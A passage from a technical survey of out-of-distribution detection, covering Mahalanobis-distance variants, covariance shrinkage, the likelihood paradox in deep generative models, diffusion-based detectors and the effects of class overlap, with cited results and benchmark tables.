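| LOF | 0.930 | 0.872 | 0.835 | 0.734 |

No distance was best everywhere. LOF was the most consistent in these four tests, but with the CIFAR-100 network it rejected only 81% of random-noise images, while the other four distances rejected practically all of them.

For the CIFAR-10 network, separate matrices detected CIFAR-100 images much better than the shared matrix did, even though each was estimated from 5,000 images and the shared matrix from 50,000. Separate matrices also did better on near OOD images for the CIFAR-100 network, which had only 500 images per class for 1,664 features, too few for an invertible matrix. Sample size alone therefore doesn't explain the results, and sharing a matrix evidently hurts detection when the classes have different shapes. These results come from only two trained networks,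 so small differences mean little.

The gap between training and test distances appeared in the real features. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 classes, the t-statistic for this gap was 40.1 with separate covariance matrices, 8.8 with the shared one, and 8.9 with straight-line distance, which requires no covariance matrix. The gap that remains without a covariance matrix probably arises because a network fits its training images more tightly than new ones.

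### Estimating fewer numbers

The standard remedy is to share one covariance matrix across all classes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that this multiplies the available samples by the number of classes. It also simplifies the score. With separate matrices, the log density of class k depends on the term −½ log|Sₖ| as well as the distance, where |Sₖ| is the determinant of the class's covariance matrix and measures its overall spread. A detector that omits this term, as Maciejewski and colleagues' did, accepts too many inputs near widely spread classes.

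As a compromise, Linderman and colleagues gave each class its own matrix but used a statistical prior to pull it towards the shared one. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for near OOD images from 0.898 to 0.906. On ImageNet-1K, with 768 features and 1,000 classes, the separate matrices hold about 295 million numbers, and the AUROC fell from 0.793 with a shared matrix to 0.707 because the prior was too weak to prevent overfitting. In tests with fewer features, this model stopped improving beyond about 128.

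A diagonal covariance matrix keeps only the variance of each feature, so each class needs d numbers instead of the d(d + 1)/2 for a full matrix. In Linderman and colleagues' ImageNet tests, using a separate diagonal matrix for each class gave the prior enough information and raised the near OOD AUROC to 0.806, but the far OOD AUROC was lower than with the shared full matrix (0.909 compared with 0.927).

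However, a diagonal matrix leaves out the correlations between features. In the earlier two-feature example, it reduces the squared distance of (4, 4) from class A from 20 to 4, so the detector accepts the input. The detector would also miss the change in correlation that was easy to detect in Maciejewski and colleagues' simulation.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage mixes the sample matrix with a much simpler one:

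S_shrunk = (1 − α)S + α(trace(S)/d)I

Here I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. The formula moves every variance towards the average, so directions with zero variance get a positive variance and the matrix becomes invertible. In the example with variances from 0.14 to 2.66, an α of 0.1 raises the smallest to 0.22, which reduces its excess weight from about seven to four and a half. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix.

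The clearest evidence for shrinkage comes from chatbots that must recognise requests outside their known categories. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) trained a language model with 768 features on five examples per category, 60 in total. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.85. When they kept the same trained model but computed the covariance from about 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 0.99, with most of the gain coming from the first 400 examples. The features therefore already contained the necessary information, but the poor covariance estimate had prevented the detector from using it.

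A chatbot's developer would not have those extra examples, so Talur and colleagues tested fixes that use only the original 60. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 and the Ledoit–Wolf method both gave an AUROC of 0.94, and a diagonal matrix was almost as good. With three broader categories, and therefore only 15 examples, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.95. Shrinkage made no difference with 150 categories and ten examples of each.

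However, the repaired detector was barely better than simpler scores. On the 60-example task, a score based only on the classifier's outputs also reached 0.94. The unrepaired detector can also work better on real features than on simulated ones. With 150 categories and five examples of each, Talur and colleagues had 750 examples for 768 features, close to the ratio at which the detector failed in simulation. Its AUROC was still 0.94 without the repair.

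Shrinkage removes some of the correlation that the sample matrix captures correctly. *COMBOOD* (2026) uses a similar method, adding a constant to the diagonal, and notes that a large constant makes the score nearly proportional to straight-line distance. The α that makes the matrix most accurate also may not give the best detector. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions* (2025) instead derives a form of shrinkage designed specifically for detection performance.

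The benefits of shrinkage vary by task. *MM++* (2026), a recent detector that uses several network layers, applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage because its covariance matrices may not be invertible otherwise. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses the same kind of safeguard for images but found that it had little effect on performance. Shrinkage is also limited because the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions of high variance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines how much shrinkage can help when known and unknown inputs differ mainly in those directions.

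### Feature normalisation

The rescaling in *Mahalanobis++* addresses a different problem, variation in the lengths of feature vectors, and leaves the number of samples and features unchanged. In a high-dimensional Gaussian class, nearly all vectors have about the same length, but in SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes.

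Rescaling reduced this network's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a collection of unknown images checked for accidental examples of known classes. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five collections, it reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. Before rescaling, SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of at least 10% on ten of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as noise. After rescaling, it had none that high.

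Rescaling feature vectors to unit length discards any information carried by their length. For one vision transformer whose vector lengths already matched the Gaussian model, rescaling raised the average FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* therefore makes the strength of rescaling adjustable by dividing each vector by its length to the power β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives *Mahalanobis++*. The best value varied widely between networks. Choosing β from in-distribution data alone gave an average FPR95 of 35.3% over 12 networks, compared with 36.0% for full rescaling and 37.2% for none, so the average gain was fairly small.

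### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Relative Mahalanobis distance, the correction for near OOD inputs described earlier, reduces the noise from uninformative features. In a direction where the known classes have the same mean, the class model and the single Gaussian fitted to all the classes are almost identical, so their contributions nearly cancel.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* shows this in a simulation where known and unknown inputs differed in only one feature. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83, while the relative Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images differed clearly from CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions of greatest variance but looked similar to them in the rest. The relative distance almost removed the contribution of the remaining directions and raised the AUROC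 from 0.75 to 0.81.

But the cancellation can also remove useful evidence. If an unknown input deviates only in a direction in which the known classes do not differ, the relative distance will largely fail to reflect it. With a single known class, as in Maciejewski and colleagues' first simulations, the two Gaussians are the same, so every input scores zero.

The gain also depends on the network. After further training on CIFAR-100, a vision transformer had an AUROC of 0.944 with the ordinary distance and 0.931 with the relative one, possibly because that training had already removed the uninformative variation. Directions of low variance can also be more informative than those of high variance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* reports that one vision transformer's best results came mainly from directions of low variance. Principal component analysis usually discards these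 directions, so it could make detection worse.

### Neighbour distances

The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training input, usually after rescaling each feature vector to length 1. Like LOF, it needs no covariance matrix and assumes nothing about the shape of a class. But it weights every direction equally and has to store the training features. Storing 2,048 features for each of a million ImageNet images takes about two billion numbers, compared with about four million for 1,000 class means and a shared covariance matrix.

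In *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021) replaced the Mahalanobis distance in Lee and colleagues' multi-layer detector with LOF. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, FPR95 fell from 46% to 36%. It fell to 34% when they used a separate LOF model for each class and compared feature vectors by angle. On an ImageNet task with the EfficientNet-B3 network, both LOF and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.98. LOF did not need the small image alterations that Lee and colleagues' method had to tune, but both detectors used unknown images to choose the layer weights.

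### Current benchmark results

*MahaVar* (2026) compares detectors under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. Its own detector adds a term to *Mahalanobis++* for how much an input's distances to the class means vary, since an in-distribution input is usually close to one mean and far from the others. The table also includes NNGuide, which weights a confidence score by the input's similarity to its nearest training inputs. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, averaged over several collections of unknown images and, for ImageNet, over three networks.

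| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.899 / 51.3% | 0.787 / 79.9% | 0.808 / 66.4% |
| KNN | 0.918 / 45.7% | 0.784 / 78.7% | 0.834 / 63.1% |
| NNGuide | 0.902 / 40.4% | 0.807 / 78.1% | 0.864 / 56.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.881 / 66.5% | 0.669 / 90.7% | 0.802 / 62.9% |
| *Mahalanobis++* | 0.908 / 49.6% | 0.828 / 70.3% | 0.878 / 47.4% |
| *MahaVar* | 0.911 / 45.6% | 0.838 / 68.0% | 0.886 / 44.7% |

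Estimation error is unlikely to explain the poor results of the plain Mahalanobis distance here. The CIFAR networks have d = 512 features and share one matrix estimated from n = 50,000 images, so √(1 − d/n) is 0.995. Rescaling the vectors adds no data, yet it raises the CIFAR-100 AUROC from 0.669 to 0.828. A shortage of samples is a serious problem when each class has its own matrix or the training set is very small. For large image sets with a shared matrix, a poorly fitting model and uninformative directions probably matter more.

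*Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tested whether high dimensionality caused the Mahalanobis detector's poor results on chest X-rays. Reducing the number of features did not help, and the paper suggests instead that the features were hard to describe with a Gaussian.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared detectors on four image sets and also found that the learned features largely determined which detectors worked. Near OOD images remain the hardest to detect. On ImageNet, *MahaVar* had an FPR95 of 76% for the near OOD set SSB-Hard and 16% for the nature photographs of iNaturalist.

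## Why an accurate density can still miss anomalies

Deep generative models, neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data, are far more flexible than Gaussians, but they still miss some unknown inputs that look easy to detect. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the models themselves or the use of density as a score.

### How generative models compute a density

A normalising flow (unrelated to the network flows in traffic data) is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length. Training makes the z values of the training images resemble samples from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian with density p_z. The density of an image is then:

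log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Many flows use coupling layers to make this term easy to compute. A coupling layer leaves half of its input values unchanged and uses them to calculate how to scale and shift the other half. Its log determinant is the sum of the logs of its scaling factors.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short random code and learns to rebuild the image from it. Computing the image's exact density, p(x), would require averaging over all possible codes, so a VAE typically gives only a lower bound on log p(x), and detectors use that bound instead.

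### The likelihood paradox

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs. They then measured the likelihood (the density under the model) of house-number images from SVHN. They reported it in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

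Under a flow trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and images of house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log density of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher on average. A flow trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (1.833 bits per dimension, compared with 2.958 for clothing). A VAE and a PixelCNN, which predicts one pixel at a time, likewise gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods, and averaging five flows did not help. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods.

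Nalisnick and colleagues explained this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less in every colour channel. Moving the pixels of either collection towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, and single-colour images had the highest likelihoods.

This failure persisted in later models, including the continuous-time flows of *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021). *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites AUROCs below 0.10 for flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. When Kim and Yoon, who wrote the paper, added slight random noise to the SVHN images, the AUROC rose to almost 1. The flow's likelihood evidently depends much more on an image's smoothness than on its content.

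### The typical set

The region around the point of highest density can contain almost no samples. For a standard Gaussian with d = 3,072 independent features, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the log density is a constant minus ½‖x‖², so it is highest at the origin. But the squared length ‖x‖² of a sample averages d, with a standard deviation of about 78. Almost every sample therefore lies in a thin shell about 55 units from the origin, and fewer than one in ten trillion lie within 50 units of it.

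The density at the origin is about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density in the shell, but the volume at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, so the region near the origin is far too small to contain many samples.

A detector that rejects inputs with low density accepts the origin, even if it uses the true density. It also accepts nearly every input from an unknown Gaussian with the same mean as the known inputs and half their standard deviation. Those inputs have an average squared length of 768, compared with 3,072 for the known inputs, so their log density under the known distribution is 1,152 higher on average.

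The typical set is the region where the log density is close to its average. For a single input, it contains every x with |log p(x) + H| ≤ ε, where H is the entropy (minus the average log density) and ε is a small tolerance. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed rejecting inputs outside this set, whether their density is too low or too high. In the Gaussian example, the log density at the origin is 39 standard deviations above average, so this test easily rejects it.

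But the choice of the typical set is somewhat arbitrary. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider a long sequence of coin flips that each come up 1 with probability 75%. The most probable single sequence is all ones, which is outside the typical set. Replacing one of the sequences in the set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high total probability therefore cannot justify rejecting the all-ones sequence.

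Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The origin has an unusual length, but its coordinates average 0, which is typical. Conversely, the point (1, 1, …, 1) has exactly the typical length √d, so the typicality test accepts it, even though its coordinates average 1, about 55 standard deviations from the expected value.

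### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density is the wrong quantity to threshold. If an invertible function f rewrites each input without losing information, the same inputs should remain anomalous. But the density changes:

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. With several features, the determinant of the matrix of f's partial derivatives replaces f′.

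For example, suppose a factory makes cubes with side lengths s between 0 and 1, and the density of s is 2s. An inspector could record the side length, the area of one face (s²) or the volume (s³). Each of these determines the other two, but they give different densities:

| Cube | Density of side length, 2s | Density of face area, 1 | Density of volume, 2/(3s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.33 |
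| s = 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.83 |

The small cube looks more anomalous if we measure the cubes by side length, but the large one does if we measure them by volume. A detector that rejects the 5% of cubes with the lowest density would reject those with sides below 0.22 if it used side length and those with sides above 0.97 if it used volume. If it used face area, the density would be the same everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test could tell any of the cubes apart.

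Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the density is positive everywhere, some invertible change of variables gives the inputs almost any density ranking. With two or more features, another such change can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, as a normalizing flow does, therefore doesn't determine which inputs are anomalous.

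Replacing a column of a table with its logarithm can change which rows have the lowest density. Nonlinear changes like this are common. Linear changes of units don't affect the order, because they multiply every density by the same constant.

The ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the factor |f′(x)| cancels. Thresholding p(x) alone is equivalent to thresholding its ratio to a uniform density, which amounts to assuming that unknown inputs are uniform in the chosen coordinates. In the example, assuming that defective cubes are uniform in side length is very different from assuming that they are uniform in volume.

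### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues accept that density can mislead when known and unknown inputs overlap, but they doubt that this explains the failures on images. A house number would presumably never appear among CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so its true density is zero, and a change of coordinates would not alter that. A perfect model would therefore reject every house number, so the real models that accept them must have estimated the density wrongly.

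A density model can rank unknown images above known ones even when its error is very small. Suppose there are a million possible known images, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible unknown ones. A model that moves 1% of the probability from the known images to the unknown ones, spread evenly, gives each known image a probability of 0.99 in a million and each unknown image 1 in a million. Every unknown image now ranks above every known one, although the average log-likelihood of known images has fallen only from −13.82 to −13.83. Samples from the model would still be known images 99% of the time.

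Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ to give certain unknown images low likelihoods, and it did so without lowering the likelihoods of known ones. This is good evidence that the data do not make this error unavoidable. However, the training used those unknown images, which a developer would not have.

### No detector works against everything

The same paper proves a limit on all detectors, including those that know the true density of the known inputs. A detector reduces each input to a score. If different inputs share the same score, moving probability between them creates a new distribution of inputs with the same distribution of scores. If unknown inputs follow this new distribution, the detector rejects them exactly as often as known ones at any threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

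For example, suppose known inputs have two independent standard Gaussian features, so their density depends only on their distance from the origin. Flipping the sign of the second feature whenever the two signs differ produces inputs whose features always have the same sign. Their distribution is very different, but their distances from the origin have not changed, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can detect them better than chance. The product of the two features would be a better score here, but it would fail to detect some other distribution.

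The theorem shows only that every detector has some blind spot, so a detector can still work well against a particular kind of unknown input. The theorem also applies only to decisions about one input at a time. A batch of a hundred inputs with matching signs would be very easy to detect.

### Where the two accounts differ

Le Lan and Dinh and Zhang and colleagues agree that detection requires some assumption about what the unknown inputs are like. Their main disagreement is about whether known and unknown inputs overlap. A formula that Kim and Yoon take from earlier work shows why this matters. For a perfect model of the known distribution P and an unknown distribution Q, the average log density of known inputs minus that of unknown inputs is:

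KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly P describes inputs from Q. In the narrower Gaussian example, the divergence is 977, but the entropy of Q is 2,129 lower than that of P, so the total is −1,152 and the unknown inputs look more normal than the known ones. If Q lies entirely outside the support of P, the divergence is infinite and the paradox cannot occur.

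Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes every density positive. This is true, but it does little to explain the result for house-number images. A perfect model of slightly noisy CIFAR-10 images would still give them extremely low densities unless they were very close to real CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of no overlap cannot be tested, but it is more plausible than overlap for the house-number images. Overlap is much more likely for an attack that imitates normal traffic, and Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies in full to that case.

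When known and unknown inputs overlap, a wrong density model can detect the unknown ones better than the true density does. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unknown inputs from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring by the true density amounts to ranking inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that places the known mean far below 0 effectively ranks inputs by x itself, which raises the AUROC to 0.921. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with images. They treated one Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second on its samples. The second model detected photographs of celebrities slightly better than the first (0.98 compared with 0.96), although it fitted the samples less well.

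### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the paradox to background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit. Its method compares an image's likelihood under the original model with its likelihood under a second model trained on randomly altered copies of the training data, so the background should largely cancel out. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) instead corrects for each image's complexity, which amounts to using an image compressor as the second model.

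*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared both corrections on a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The table gives the AUROC for four kinds of unknown image.

| Unknown images | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
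| Scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Each correction fixes the failure on digits but lowers another score from nearly perfect to about chance. A density ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but how well it works depends on how well its second model represents the unknown inputs.

Typicality tests help detect unknown inputs whose likelihood is too high. Zhang and colleagues think the tests help because they compensate for estimation error. If so, the tests' success is not evidence that unknown images really lie in high-density regions. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) notes that the tests cannot work when known and unknown inputs have similar likelihoods.

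Kim and Yoon's own method adds noise to each image before a normalizing flow computes its likelihood. A separate pretrained network measures how similar the image is to the training data, and less similar images get more noise. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that version, all the information about the image comes from the similarity measure, so the method is effectively a nearest-neighbour detector.

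### Flows on a classifier's features

Another option is to fit the flow to a classifier's features, which should describe the content of an image better than its pixels do. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) did this for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, after rescaling each feature vector to length 1. The flow's AUROC was 0.982 on images of textures, against 0.904 for ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing a score from the classifier's outputs. But on the nature photographs of iNaturalist the flow's AUROC was 0.818, against 0.964 for ReAct, and the flow also did worse on two sets of scenes.

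With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the flow detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.961 after one pass through the training data. Further training improved the fit to known images but reduced the AUROC to 0.844. Cook and colleagues therefore stopped after one pass. The best stopping point depends on the unknown data, so there is no general way to find it in advance.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector. As they moved its covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, the model fitted ImageNet features less well but detected unknown classes better. Such shrinkage can therefore improve detection for reasons unrelated to estimation error.

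A density can also be accurate at the wrong level of detail. Suppose the known data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common. A model that learns the frequency of each breed assigns a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat's, a difference that is useless for detecting other animals.

### Diffusion models

Most recent generative detectors use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The simplest approach adds noise to an input, restores it with the model, and uses the restoration error as the anomaly score. Li and colleagues tested a related score, the diffusion loss, with a model trained on ImageNet. It detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on textures, which the model often restored accurately even though it had never been trained on them.

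Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that restoration error can miss unknown inputs even with an ideal denoiser. In a simple version of their example, known inputs are at −1 or 1 and unknown inputs are at 0. Under heavy noise, the denoiser's best guess is close to 0 for every input, so the squared error is about 1 for known inputs and almost 0 for unknown ones. But the best guess is most sensitive to small changes in the input near 0, so this sensitivity can distinguish unknown inputs from known ones. DUO therefore combines the restoration error with a measure of how strongly the network's intermediate features respond to small changes in the input.

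The table gives AUROCs from their tests. DDPM-OOD uses restoration error, and EigenScore uses the denoiser's uncertainty. The first column is an average over 12 pairs of image sets. In the other column headings, the known set comes first.

| Detector | Average | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.484 |
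| Typicality test | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.464 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.496 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.427 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.544 |

DUO has largely solved the original house-number problem, but it barely beats chance at detecting celebrity faces when CIFAR-100 is the known data. Its advantage comes from using more information than the likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise criticises earlier corrections for using only one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. Its method uses the responses of many parts of a model to judge whole batches of inputs.

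The gain from DUO is less clear for a system that already has a classifier. In Cook and colleagues' tests, the highest class probability of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 0.886 on house numbers, 0.859 on CIFAR-100 and 0.906 on celebrity faces. DUO scored 0.986, 0.876 and 0.872 on the same sets, although the two studies used different networks. DUO works without class labels, but it needs a diffusion model trained on the known data and runs that model 197 times per image. This takes about 0.28 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, which would be too slow for many real-time systems.

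## What happens when classes overlap

Two known classes overlap when some of their inputs have similar features. An input in the shared region comes from the training distribution but could belong to either class, so it may be misclassified or needlessly rejected. A known class can also overlap with an unknown one. Inputs from the unknown class then look normal, and the detector misses some of them.

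### Ambiguous inputs and unknown inputs

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cars from vans by length alone. Cars average 4.5 metres and vans 6 metres. Lengths in each class are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the two classes are equally common. One detector uses the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class and rejects values above 2.7. A second uses the classifier's confidence, its highest class probability, and rejects values below 64%. Each detector accepts 95% of cars and vans.

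| Vehicle | Squared distance | Confidence | Distance detector | Confidence detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van, 5.25 m (known) | 2.25 | 50% | accept | reject |
| Car, 3.5 m (known) | 4 | almost 100% | reject | accept |
| Tractor, 4.25 m (unknown) | 0.25 | 99.8% | accept | accept |
| Bus, 10 m (unknown) | 64 | almost 100% | reject | accept |

The distance detector accepts the tractor because the tractor is about as long as an average car. The confidence detector also accepts it, because a vehicle of that length is much more likely to be a car than a van. The confidence detector accepts the bus too, though it is far longer than any normal van, but rejects the 5.25-metre van. Rejecting the van may be worthwhile, because the classifier would misclassify half of the known vehicles of that length, but it does not show that the van is unknown.

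Changing the threshold cannot fix the error on the tractor without rejecting the many cars of similar length. Adding another feature, such as wheel size, might fix it. Whether two classes overlap therefore depends on the features as well as the classes.

Li and colleagues found both kinds of error in trained networks. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network often divides its probability among several labels. When the researchers compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred in a small network trained on automobiles and trucks, which classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three sets of unknown images, using the highest class probability as the score gave an average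 FPR95 of 66.5%.

A common proposal for telling ambiguity from novelty is to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having limited data. One way to measure it is to train several classifiers and see how much they disagree. But more data makes the classifiers agree, even about unknown inputs. In the vehicle example, every well-trained classifier would put the boundary near 5.25 metres, so they would all call the tractor a car. Li and colleagues tested this on images of airplanes, dogs and trucks with a Bayesian classifier, which averages over many plausible parameter settings. It got worse at detecting unknown images as the training set grew. The classifier was linear, though, and the plausible settings of a more flexible model might disagree more in regions without training data.

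### Holding out one class as the anomaly

In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) measured how class overlap affects a common way of evaluating anomaly detectors. The evaluator holds out one of a dataset's K classes as the anomaly, fits a detector to the other K − 1 without using their labels, and computes an AUROC, then repeats this for each class.

To measure overlap, Ascárate and colleagues find the k nearest neighbours of each input i by straight-line distance and count how many belong to a different class:

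ℓₖ(i) = (1/k) ∑ⱼ 1(yⱼ ≠ yᵢ)

Here j runs over the k neighbours, and the term in the sum is 1 if the classes differ and 0 if they match. The neighbourhood leakage of the dataset, Lₖ, is the average of ℓₖ(i) over all inputs. If four of an image's five nearest neighbours come from other classes, its leakage is 0.8. With ten equally common classes, random neighbours would give an average leakage of about 0.9.

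They measured leakage both in raw pixels and in the codes of a VAE, and tested three detectors: nearest-neighbour distance, local outlier factor and isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random splits isolate it. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each row of the table summarises 30 AUROCs, one for each detector on each of the ten held-out classes.

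| Dataset and features | Leakage | Share of AUROCs below 0.5 | Share within 0.05 of chance | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VAE codes | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, VAE codes | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
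| Imagenette, VAE codes | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector ranked the held-out class as more normal than the normal classes. This can easily happen when an unknown class lies in a dense region. If tractors average 4.5 metres in length, like cars, but vary only half as much, most of them are closer to the average car length than most cars are. The distance detector's AUROC is then about 0.30.

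In CIFAR-10 pixels, 13 of the 30 AUROCs were below chance (0.5), and at least nine of those were below 0.45. In Imagenette pixels, the below-chance results could all have been only slightly below 0.5.

Reversing the score would raise the AUROC for the tractors from 0.30 to 0.70. But a developer has to choose the direction before knowing what the unknown inputs will look like, and the reversed detector would treat the 10-metre bus as extremely normal. Direction instability, which measures this problem, is one minus the share of held-out classes that favour the more common direction. Classes with results near chance count for neither direction. In CIFAR-10 pixels, only half of the classes favoured the more common direction.

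Even when reversing the detector is correct, it may not help much. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the reversed detector would catch only about 10% of the tractors, because many cars are also close to the average length. A more complex detector might score above 0.5 on a particular held-out class, but Ascárate and colleagues warn that it could do so by exploiting quirks of that dataset.

Leakage is a useful warning sign, but it does not fully predict the failures. On Fashion-MNIST, the VAE codes had slightly lower leakage than the pixels, yet the share of below-chance results rose from 0.03 with pixels to 0.23 with the codes, possibly because leakage ignores how spread out the classes are. A compact unknown class can lie closer to normal inputs than the members of a scattered normal class lie to each other, even if few of its nearest neighbours come from other classes. Computing leakage also requires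 labelled examples of the held-out class, so a developer can measure overlap among known classes but not with a class that nobody has seen.

### What a classifier's features leave out

A trained classifier's features usually separate the known classes much better than pixels do, but this does not necessarily help with unknown classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network could learn to tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning the details that distinguish cats from dogs.

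To estimate how well any detector could do with a network's features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both known and unknown images, with their true labels. A real detector would not have the unknown examples. Even so, in tests on held-out images with four networks trained on ImageNet, the classifier could not fully separate known images from difficult unknown ones. In a separate test on ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was below 0.95 even with features from the largest network, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

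This gap may be reducible, although Li and colleagues call it irreducible. A detector with a curved boundary might separate the features better, and earlier layers of the network may contain information that the last features lack. Still, practical detectors did considerably worse than the linear classifier, partly because they could not identify which features were relevant to the unknown class.

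Training on more varied data can help, because a network that has to distinguish more things learns more features. But it also makes benchmark results harder to interpret. In a comparison of 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, performed much better on ImageNet-OOD. The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, so those networks had already been trained on the supposedly unknown classes.

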